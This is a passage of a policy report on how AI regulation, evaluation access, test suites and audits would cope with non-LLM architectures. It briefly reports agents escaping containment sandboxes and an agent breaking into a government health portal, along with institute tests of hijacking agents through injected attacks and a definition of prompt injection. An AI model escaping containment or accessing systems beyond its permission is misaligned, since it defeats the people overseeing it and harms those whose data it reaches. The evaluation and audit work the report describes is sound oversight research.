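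Officials can designate a model only once they know something about it. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including a description of the architecture and training process, and give it to the AI Office on request. However, providers of free and open-source models may be exempt unless their model poses systemic risk. The AI Office might therefore lack this documentation for an open-source learner when deciding whether it poses such a risk. A developer could also avoid designation by keeping its system off the market, or by selling a composite system that contains no general-purpose model.

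### Capability triggers

A capability trigger imposes legal duties on a system when tests show it can do something dangerous, such as guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes the FRONTIER Act as basing obligations on what a system can do, but the bill's July text classifies developers by compute and money. The EU AI Act is closer to a capability trigger because its compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities.

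A law based directly on capabilities would cover a dangerous system however its maker had built it, but it would work only if evaluators had a valid test for that kind of system. It would also apply late, when somebody might already have stolen the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that capabilities would be a more direct basis for regulation than compute, but points out that developers often discover them only after training, or even after release.

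Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a trigger gives developers an incentive not to test. If a bad result brings expensive duties, a company may prefer not to run the test or not to publish what it finds. They would still consider a cautiously written trigger for systems that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities. A legislature could reduce the temptation by making tests compulsory, but it would then need another trigger to determine which developers must test.

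### Activity triggers

Laws on dangerous pathogens often apply based on what a laboratory does. An American laboratory generally has to register before it works with anthrax, whatever its budget. For AI, legislators have mainly considered recursive self-improvement as a trigger. This is when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for this activity. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, and if the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government's AI centre at NIST track AI self-improvement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

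Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case where this kind of trigger would help. A developer uses a legally covered model to discover a new architecture, then trains a second model that needs too little compute to be covered. Under a law based on compute, regulators would have to decide whether the second model is covered because the first one was, and whether that changes if people did half the work. A duty to disclose AI-driven research would apply before the second model existed.

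This makes it the earliest trigger for a new architecture, but only if AI does much of the work of discovering that architecture. People who invented one by hand, with a few small experiments, would have nothing to disclose. Officials would also need to define "little human involvement". Programmers widely use AI to write code, so a broad definition would cover most of the software industry, while a narrow one would let a developer avoid disclosure by having an employee approve each step.

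### The small firm and the giant

The table applies these triggers to the two most different cases. It again assumes that the planner's training took slightly more than 10^26 operations.

| Trigger | Low-compute learner, built by a small firm | Video-trained planner, built by a giant |
|---|---|---|
| Spending above $1 billion a year | Not covered | Covered, probably before training begins |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not covered: too little compute | Doubtful: "generality of output" |
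| EU designation | Possible once the learner is on the market | Not needed if the planner counts as a general-purpose model |
| Capability | Covered if somebody runs the right test | Covered if there is a test that needs no text |
| AI-driven research | Covered only if AI did much of the research and the law has no minimum size | Covered if AI did much of the research |

The small firm would have to repeat its final training run more than 140,000 times to spend $1 billion. A lower spending limit would fail, as a lower compute threshold would, because it would cover nearly every company that trains a model. Designation and capability triggers could cover the learner, but only after its maker had built it and somebody had recognised what it could do.

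The giant company is much easier to regulate, particularly if it also sells LLMs. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, it would already have duties covering all its risky work, including the planner. Under the House bill, its LLMs would make it a frontier developer, but its risk framework would have to cover only its "frontier models". If the planner was not a foundation model as the bill defines the term, the company could publish a complete framework without mentioning the planner.

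### Combining triggers

In September 2024, California's governor commissioned what became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report divides thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost of the model, its measured properties or its impact on society. It recommends choosing a threshold that suits the law's purpose. Headcount or revenue may be suitable if legislators want to protect start-ups, whereas a law against misuse should base its threshold on what models can do.

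Practical considerations may then change the choice of trigger. Unlike compute, test results become known only after training, and the number of users only after release. A law therefore cannot use the number of users to decide who must take care over training data. The choice also depends on whether people can agree on how to measure the trigger and whether outsiders can check the result. The report cites an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. As a result, few appeared to comply.

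Like Heim and Koessler, Bommasani and colleagues would use training compute at most as a first filter. They also caution against thresholds based on general measures of a developer's size, such as employees or total sales, because small companies can build very influential models, as China's DeepSeek did. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test partly avoids this problem because it counts spending on AI, but it would still miss a firm that matched the leaders cheaply. Test results and impact seem promising to Bommasani and colleagues, although they doubt that existing evaluations are reliable enough. They want legislators to be able to replace the measure a threshold uses, as well as change the threshold's value.

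If AI architecture changes, which developers a law covers will depend heavily on whether it joins its conditions with "and" or "or". California, New York and the FRONTIER Act use "and" for their heavier duties, so each added condition exempts more developers. A law that applied to developers with either high spending or a dangerous test result would cover the planner's maker immediately and could cover the learner's maker later.

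### Legal certainty and small firms

Companies can object that designation and capability triggers prevent them from knowing their duties in advance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) claims in a policy framework that the Trump administration is regularly preventing releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If so, developers already face something like designation, without published criteria or a clear procedure. The EU's version is less arbitrary, because the Commission has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII and a developer can challenge its decision in court, but the resulting duties would still surprise a firm that had planned for none.

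American agencies have less room to interpret a vague definition broadly. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two legal limits on them. Courts stopped deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute in 2024, and under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Congress could give an agency a power like the Commission's, but it would have to do so explicitly.

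Small firms complain instead that they cannot afford the paperwork. The Office of Rep. Obernolte released a statement praising the FRONTIER Act for covering only firms with large research budgets, so that smaller innovators can spend their time building. Exempting small firms is sensible in most cases, but it would also exempt the one that built the learner.

Workplace safety law has a partial solution. Bommasani and colleagues mention that American employers with ten or fewer workers are largely exempt from keeping injury records. They must still report a death at work within eight hours. An AI law could excuse small firms from audits and published frameworks but require them to notify the government of a dangerous test result. The firms would still need a reason to test and someone able to do it. Few start-ups employ, for example, a chemist who knows which steps in making a nerve agent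 are hard.

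## Pre-deployment access and the institutes' test suites

A legal trigger determines which developers have duties. To find out whether a particular system is dangerous, evaluators also need access to it and tests that work on it. Since 2024 they have mostly got access through voluntary agreements, and they have written most of their tests for LLMs.

### What the agreements contain

The US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The centre later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That left Meta as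 the only major American developer without an agreement. Meta said in June that it hoped to sign soon, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators test models before and after release, and specialists from other parts of government can take part, in classified facilities if necessary. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

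Developers also frequently supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. If an LLM refuses a question about nerve agents, it may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but be trained not to share it. An evaluator needs to know which, because somebody may later bypass the refusal.

These voluntary agreements are weak as contracts because the centre cannot block a release. In return, developers get expert testing and perhaps closer ties with Washington, which may be more valuable. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that such ties can help a company win government contracts.

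President Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added an official procedure. Agencies must measure models' cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and their developers can offer the government early access. The definition mentions neither compute nor text, so a model built by any method could qualify, but only on its cyber ability. The video-trained planner might run a chemistry laboratory better than any student and still fall outside the order because it can't write code.

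Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised the procedure on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or a start date. The document was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outside experts therefore can't check how well the procedure would suit a new kind of system.

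AISI works on similar terms. In October 2025 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute tested models before and after release in "voluntary collaboration" with developers. It had tested over 30 since November 2023, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). *AI Security Institute*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists access agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The list may be incomplete, since Narayan declined in January 2026 to give a "running commentary" on the models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

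Some developers let the institutes do much more than put questions to a model and read its answers. In October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had worked with the British and American institutes to strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* connects this work with an AISI update on the "deep system access" that developers had provided.

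### What the EU adds

The EU's AI Office can demand access, which neither AISI nor the US centre can do. RUSI explains that the AI Office may request information and documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate models under Article 92, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. Article 92 also allows it to request source code. These powers apply only to general-purpose AI models, so they probably wouldn't cover the composite system. They are also most useful after release, because a model's maker generally becomes a "provider" under the Act only by putting the model on the market.

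The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps cover the earlier period. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter commits them to independent outside evaluation of models with systemic risk, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to run lighter tests during development at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training compute.

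According to RUSI, the Code calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, and laboratories hesitate to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator. The vague wording has one advantage if the architecture changes, because appropriate access to the planner could mean a simulator and a robot body without an amendment to the Code. However, the developer could also claim that a filmed demonstration was appropriate.

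*Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), which draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, tries to make the idea more precise with a matrix that maps types of access to the risks they create. The matrix would need some revision for the low-compute learner. LLM developers guard their weights closely because training new ones costs so much, whereas the learner's maker would mainly want to protect its cheap training method. An evaluator could do most of her work without seeing that method.

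### What the agreements depend on

All these arrangements depend on five conditions: a few known developers, a finished model, a release date, safeguards that the developer can remove, and goodwill.

Every developer that has announced an agreement with the US centre makes LLMs. No institute appears to have announced one with AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence or any other company founded on a different approach, though AISI might have an undisclosed one. Google DeepMind also works on world models and robots, and its agreement with the US centre might cover these, but the text isn't public. NIST says the drafters of the agreements wanted the "flexibility required to rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". If they wrote "AI system" instead of "language model", Google DeepMind's agreement would probably cover a planner it built.

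Ineffable Intelligence is in London and AMI Labs is in Paris, so AISI could easily approach both. AISI might have little to test at first, and a young company might see no benefit in being tested. But an early agreement would at least give the institute a contact and some idea of how to connect the company's system to the institute's equipment.

Lawyers could fairly easily write agreements that don't depend on a finished model and a release date. For the continual learner, an agreement could provide for a monthly test on a copy taken that day. The difficulty would be the workload, because an institute that tests an LLM once would have to test the learner twelve times a year. If 1,000 customers each had their own diverging copy, the institute could test only a sample. A group that never intends to release its system is harder to deal with, because it has no launch to delay and no customers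 to reassure.

Whether a developer can remove a system's safeguards depends on how the system is built. LLM developers usually teach refusals after pre-training and place separate filters around the finished model, so they can keep a version from before the refusal training or switch off the filters. The composite system's safeguards might be even easier to remove if they sit in one component that an engineer can take out. The continual learner may acquire caution and skill from the same experience, and its developer might then be unable to remove the caution without damaging the skill. The planner might have no refusals, only speed and force limits in the robots it controls.

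### The interruption of autumn 2026

Developers' goodwill has already failed once to secure access, mainly because of a US government order. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Four days earlier, however, the US Commerce Secretary had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Read literally, the order included AISI's British staff. RUSI reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid compliance problems.

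Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI when it launched the model on 1 September, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model. According to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

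Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet earlier that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee in writing that the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either the American review of Astra was already complete, or the policy was less strict than the official suggested.

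On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would again test models before release. The two press reports are 17 days apart, but this is only a rough measure of the interruption because the date of the request is not public. Counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the interruption lasted 40 days.

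Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and also credited a recent summit with King Charles III, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Technology had little to do with how AISI lost and regained access. AISI had the same staff, tools and agreements on 25 September as on the 23rd. An institute could adapt perfectly to the planner and still never get access to it if an American company built it and the US government objected. A change of architecture might help Britain if the new systems were built in London or Paris, because developers there would not normally need to consider a request from the White House.

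The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants the law to require access rather than leave it to companies' goodwill. In July 2026 it called for a regulator with powers to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Such powers would help with a reluctant company that wanted to sell in Britain, but they would have been much less useful with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations.

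### Testing during development and internal use

A test just before release comes too late if a system does damage while its developer is still working on it, as happened repeatedly in 2026. Australian officials disclosed, for instance, that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that agents escaped over the summer from the isolated environments meant to contain them, and that companies discovered nearly all such cases afterwards.

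Governments have begun to move testing earlier. The US centre already evaluates unreleased models, and under the June order a developer can consult the government about a model still under development. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers report on the risks of using their models internally. If testing starts with internal use, evaluators no longer need a release date or a fixed version. They could monitor what the continual learner learns and limit how much it may change before it is tested again.

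Embedded evaluators have more access because they work inside the company, where they can follow training as it happens, question engineers and read internal records. In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies committed to embedding outside experts with the power to blow the whistle. Sanger compares them with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, who visit nuclear sites. The comparison makes the accord look stronger than it is, because the agency selects its own inspectors and works under binding agreements with states. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

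The accord's signatories met officials on 3 December to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The announced milestones include no date for the embedded experts.

Embedding an evaluator in the company should suit a new architecture better than any other access arrangement. An evaluator who had spent a year at the company that makes the planner would know what it could do long before anyone had written a formal test for it. She might also be the first outsider to hear that the company had changed its approach. But the company would have to let her in, and the small firm behind the low-compute learner has signed no accord. An evaluator who works with a company's engineers every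 day may also come to share their view of what is safe.

### Four layers of a test suite

Access is useful only if the institute has tests to run. A test suite has four layers, which depend on language to very different degrees.

The lowest layer is the infrastructure of secure rooms, isolated computers and software that runs the tests. AISI's main software is Inspect, which it released as open source in May 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of problems, a solver that gets answers from the model and a scorer that judges the results. For a questionnaire, the solver sends a question and the scorer compares the reply with the correct answer. For an agent, the solver lets the model issue commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that evaluators can delete afterwards. The scorer then checks what changed in the sandbox, and Inspect logs every step.

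Inspect exchanges messages with a model, while the planner turns camera images into movements. Programmers would have to write new code to connect the two and replace most of the solvers, but they could probably keep the logging, the scheduling and the general division of each test into problem, procedure and score.

Threat knowledge includes judgements about which steps most amateurs fail at, as in the chemical-weapons example. AISI and the US centre have built up this knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and a new architecture would change little of it. It may be incomplete, however, because specialists who have spent years asking what a chatbot could teach an amateur may have thought less about a system that does the work itself.

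Task environments are places where a system can act, such as a simulated company network, a folder of faulty software or a laboratory. Any system that can act could in principle attempt the tasks, but most of the environments expect typed commands because LLMs produce them. A planner that can repair a pump but cannot produce typed commands would be unable to act in a simulated network.

The top layer consists of text prompts: question sets, conversations that test whether a model keeps to its safeguards, and instructions to the LLMs that often grade the answers. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a five-language benchmark of how users probe whether they are talking to an AI. It covers speech as well as text, but it still only works on systems that use language.

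| Layer | Video-trained planner | Low-compute learner | Continual learner | Composite system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Facilities and logging usable; new connection needed | Usable | Usable, with a saved copy for each test | Usable if the institute can install the whole system |
| Threat knowledge | Mostly usable | Usable | Usable | Usable |
| Task environments | Usable only where the task is physical | Usable | Usable, but results soon go out of date | Usable on the whole system, not on its parts |
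| Text prompts | Useless | Usable | Usable on copies that evaluators then delete | Usable on the whole system |

The copies matter for the continual learner because it learns from everything it does, including taking tests. If an evaluator tests the live system, it may have learned her questions by the next month. If she stops it from learning during the test, she can't see how quickly it would pick up a dangerous skill with a little practice, which might be the most important thing to know about it.

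The table may make the low-compute learner look easier to test than it is. It can answer every question, but it learned language from its own experience instead of from human writing. It might have skills that nobody thought to ask about, and a low score might only mean that it understands the questions differently. The institute would therefore have little reason to trust the results, even though they would be complete.

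### From chat models to agents

The institutes have already been through a smaller change than a new architecture. In 2023 the leading systems were chat models, which answered one message at a time, and by 2026 they were reasoning models and agents that could work for hours. All of these systems were LLMs, but the change still shows how well the layers keep their value when the systems change.

| Published | Test | Result |
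|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AISI: five LLMs, tested on written questions and short tasks | Two models completed short agent tasks; none managed more complex ones |
| December 2024 | Both institutes: OpenAI's reasoning model o1 | Solved 45% of 40 public security exercises in the US test; the best earlier model solved 35% |
| January 2025 | US institute: whether outsiders can divert an agent from its task | Succeeded 11% of the time with existing attacks, 81% with new ones |
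| December 2025 | AISI: *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Length of some cyber tasks that models can complete doubles about every eight months |
| May 2026 | AISI: update on cyber tasks | Doubling has become faster |

The institutes had little trouble testing reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and by December both institutes had published results on the full version. They largely used the same methods they had just used on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Evaluators did have to decide how long to let a model think, since too short a limit would make it look less capable than it was.

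The January 2025 test is more worrying. The US institute started with an existing academic benchmark, whose attacks hardly ever worked on the agent being tested. The institute's evaluators then wrote new attacks for that agent, and most succeeded. If the institute had reported only the first result, it would have given false assurance about a system that was still an LLM. It could correct the result quickly because it kept the benchmark's simulated workplace and replaced only the attacks.

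AISI kept Inspect throughout and added better sandboxes and tools for running agents. It also kept its specialists in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models kept getting better at the tasks. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, their success rate rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in late 2025. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that models now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge.

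A question set that every leading model can answer no longer distinguishes between them. AISI therefore needed harder tasks, but these go out of date as well. Suppose the longest task in a cyber suite takes eight times as long as the longest that models can complete. Models will be able to complete it once the task length they can handle has doubled three times, which takes two years if each doubling takes eight months and one year if each takes four. Much of the suite therefore becomes too easy even without a change of architecture, so an institute has to budget for replacing it anyway.

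In biology, the evaluators moved towards tests that would still work after a larger change in architecture. AISI now also studies whether non-experts with an AI system succeed at laboratory work they could not previously have done. Because such a study measures what the person achieves, the person could just as well work with the planner, though the institute would have to supply a suitable robot. These studies are slower and more expensive than a questionnaire, and they need volunteers, a laboratory and careful supervision.

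The US centre adapted partly by starting new programmes. In 2026 it had an AI Agent Standards Initiative and was working on confidential evaluation methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy tools, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). The centre has since stopped publishing its evaluations, so its progress is hard to judge.

This was an easy trial in several respects. The developers were the same as before, many evaluators had used LLMs for years, and the new systems still took instructions in words. AISI had already included a few agent tasks in its first published tests. An institute that struggled with agents would almost certainly do badly with the planner, and even one that coped well with agents might do badly with it.

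There is some evidence that evaluators struggle to test agents. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press in November 2026 that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when they do something as simple as booking a flight. He said older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they can miss a serious mistake along the way. Catching such mistakes requires examining every step. An LLM agent's steps are mostly commands and sentences that a person or another LLM can read, but for the planner, an evaluator would have to work from hours of video and motor signals. No institute appears to have published a method for doing that.

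## Management standards and audits

A process standard sets rules for how an organisation works rather than for what its product can do. It should survive a change of architecture better than a test suite, because organisations with managers, engineers and records will still be the ones building new kinds of AI. Even if no institute knows how to test the video-trained planner, an auditor can ask its maker who is responsible for its safety, which risks they considered and where they recorded their decisions. But somebody must still judge whether those records make sense.

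### What a process standard demands

Most process standards require an organisation to name a responsible person, assess risks before it acts, keep records, review its methods at regular intervals and correct what went wrong. They do not specify how fast a robot arm may move. But if a robot running the planner crushes a worker's hand, the company must find out why, check whether its risk assessment had foreseen such an accident, and then change the assessment, the planner or its staff training.

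A product test sets a specific figure, and might require a robot arm to stop at least 20 centimetres from a person. The result doesn't reliably show how careful the company is, and the test is useless for an AI system without a body. A management standard's duty to assess risks applies to any system, but the company has to identify the risks itself.

### The standards in use

The main international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers organisations that provide or use AI products, and IEC (2023) describes it as the world's first standard for AI management systems. According to *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a guide by the consultancy Advisera, senior managers must approve an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibility (clause 5), then plan for risks, objectives and changes (clause 6). Later clauses deal with records, operation, internal audits, management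 reviews and corrective action. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and managing suppliers. A company may leave out a control if it explains why.

None of these clauses is specific to LLMs, but the material a company uses to carry them out can be. To assess security risks, for example, a company might use the list of risks for LLM applications published by OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The list begins with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The planner's maker would have to replace the list, but it could keep the clause that calls for a risk assessment.

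Since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set additional requirements for the outside bodies that certify companies (ISO, 2025). Its table of contents lists clauses on conflicts of interest and on generic and specific technical competence (ISO/IEC, 2025). An auditor's general knowledge of how AI projects run would still apply to the planner, but the certification body would also have to find somebody who understands robot training. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the need for competence criteria to the newness of this certification market, and an architecture shift would make the market partly new again.

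NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and has four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure and manage. Under one provision, organisations should document any risks they will not or cannot measure, which would be very useful with the planner. The framework doesn't depend on language models. But in July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers 12 risks, including "confabulation", or confident false statements. The profile defines generative AI as AI that produces synthetic content, such as text, images and video, so it wouldn't cover the planner.

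The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or policing, to run a quality management system. Article 17 lists what that management system must include, from testing procedures to an accountability framework. In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft standard for it, prEN 18286, for public comment. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The Commission does not appear to have cited this one yet, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties it supports.

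Europe has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, which iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists as a European standard. It does not replace prEN 18286, because it largely lets a company decide how much risk to accept, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of what the company would accept.

| Document | Text that would fit any AI system | LLM-specific guidance beneath it |
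|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Leadership, planning, records, internal audit, correction | None of its own; companies add lists such as OWASP's |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Impartiality; finding out what competence an audit needs | None of its own; auditors bring what they know |
| NIST framework | Govern, map, measure, manage | Mostly in the generative AI profile |
| EU AI Act, Article 17 | Quality management for high-risk systems | None; for general-purpose models, the separate Code of Practice mentions methods such as prompt engineering |

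### The new audit rules

In the summer of 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that regulation may be moving from disclosure towards third-party verification.

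The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require that they be read on its premises without note-taking. The auditor's report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

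The auditor mostly checks a risk framework that the developer wrote. The law requires the framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law prescribes no thresholds. If the planner's maker promised to run only written tests for chemical weapons, an auditor could truthfully report that the maker had kept its promise. She might also recommend testing the planner in a laboratory, but only if she understood why that mattered.

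The competence rule may not ensure that auditors understand a new architecture. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that auditors must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in safety. The statute specifies the safety of "frontier models", which today means LLMs, but a firm with ten LLM specialists would probably still meet that requirement when auditing the planner. The Act also uses California's definitions of foundation model and frontier model, so it is doubtful that the planner is covered, and the developers of the other three test systems would not need an audit.

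California has written better rules for auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition covers any AI system or model, with no compute threshold. The audit team must have the specialised expertise that its subject requires, and it must follow recognised standards "appropriate to the system or model being audited" so far as these exist, though few would exist for the planner.

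The auditor's report must also describe what she did not assess and any material gaps in her evidence. This requirement resembles the "not tested" label that would help an institute avoid giving false assurance. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules instead of some of these provisions.

California bars people from auditing work for which they had material responsibility as the company's employee in the previous 12 months, a safeguard that could become awkward after an architecture shift. The rule is sensible when hundreds of people outside a company understand its technology. But if only 30 people in the world understood the low-compute learner and 25 of them worked for its maker, for about a year the state would have to choose between independent auditors and competent ones.

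California's governor signed a companion law at about the same time. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a system in which a state agency designates "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. The agency must take the main steps by 1 January 2028 and must convene working groups on standards. Under an early version, courts hearing lawsuits over harm would have presumed that certified developers had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped that provision, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, calls the remaining framework voluntary. Developers now have less reason to take part, but the working groups could discuss how to assess a new kind of system before a statute required it.

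The White House accord has the earliest dates, with external auditors due by the end of 2026. Their reports will go to independent board committees, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand*. In December, iDNES.cz (2026) reported that an independent committee overseeing the companies' controls should meet by 31 January 2027. The minimum standards for those controls are due the same day, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

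| Arrangement | Must developers have an audit? | Main date | Would it suit a non-LLM system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yes, if large | January 2028 | Doubtful: same definitions as California |
| AB 1405 | No; regulates auditors | January 2029 | Yes |
| SB 813 | No; voluntary | January 2028 | Yes |
| White House accord | Promised, not legally binding | End of 2026 | Possibly, if made by a signatory |

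An audit can be anything from a week of interviews to permanent monitoring. To distinguish between kinds of audit, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four AI assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). At the lowest level, auditors examine specific systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should expose deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, because the top two need methods that don't yet exist.

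The levels describe how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusions, so they could apply to any architecture. But an audit firm's level might fall when the technology changed. Its staff might be able to spot a misleading LLM test result within an hour but not know what a faked result from the planner would look like.

Britain has no comparable audit duty, but it has a growing assurance industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest that AISI help set requirements for audit firms and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. They also want Inspect, AISI's testing software, to become the industry's standard tool. This would make audits cheaper and easier to compare, but it would also tie private auditors to software designed to exchange messages with a model, unless AISI kept adapting it.

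### Whether process rules outlast the technology

The argument for process rules lasting is that they bind an organisation, which can change its product without changing its legal duties. If Google DeepMind replaced its LLMs with planners, a named executive would still be responsible and the company would still have to record and correct its mistakes. ISO/IEC 42001 might keep more of its value than any other asset considered so far, measured by the share of its text that would remain usable.

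However, usable text is of little value if the procedures don't make anyone safer. The best-known study of management standards, Levine and Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), examined ISO 9001, the quality standard whose general approach ISO/IEC 42001 follows. The study compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, pairing adopters with similar non-adopters. Adopters were far more likely to stay in business. Among the companies that survived, adopters' sales grew about 9 per cent more and their employment about 10 per cent more. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

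These results are encouraging for managers but provide little evidence about safety. The researchers could match the two groups only on what they observed, so part of the gain may be because adopters were better run to begin with. ISO 9001 also aims at consistent quality, so any effect on injuries is a side effect.

A later study by Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) examined workplace inspections, which are closer to enforcement. California's safety agency had chosen workplaces for inspection at random, so the researchers could compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent after an inspection, and their cost fell by 26 per cent. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a visit from an inspector who can recognise dangerous machinery can improve safety more than a certificate does.

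Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and their plants cut pollution.

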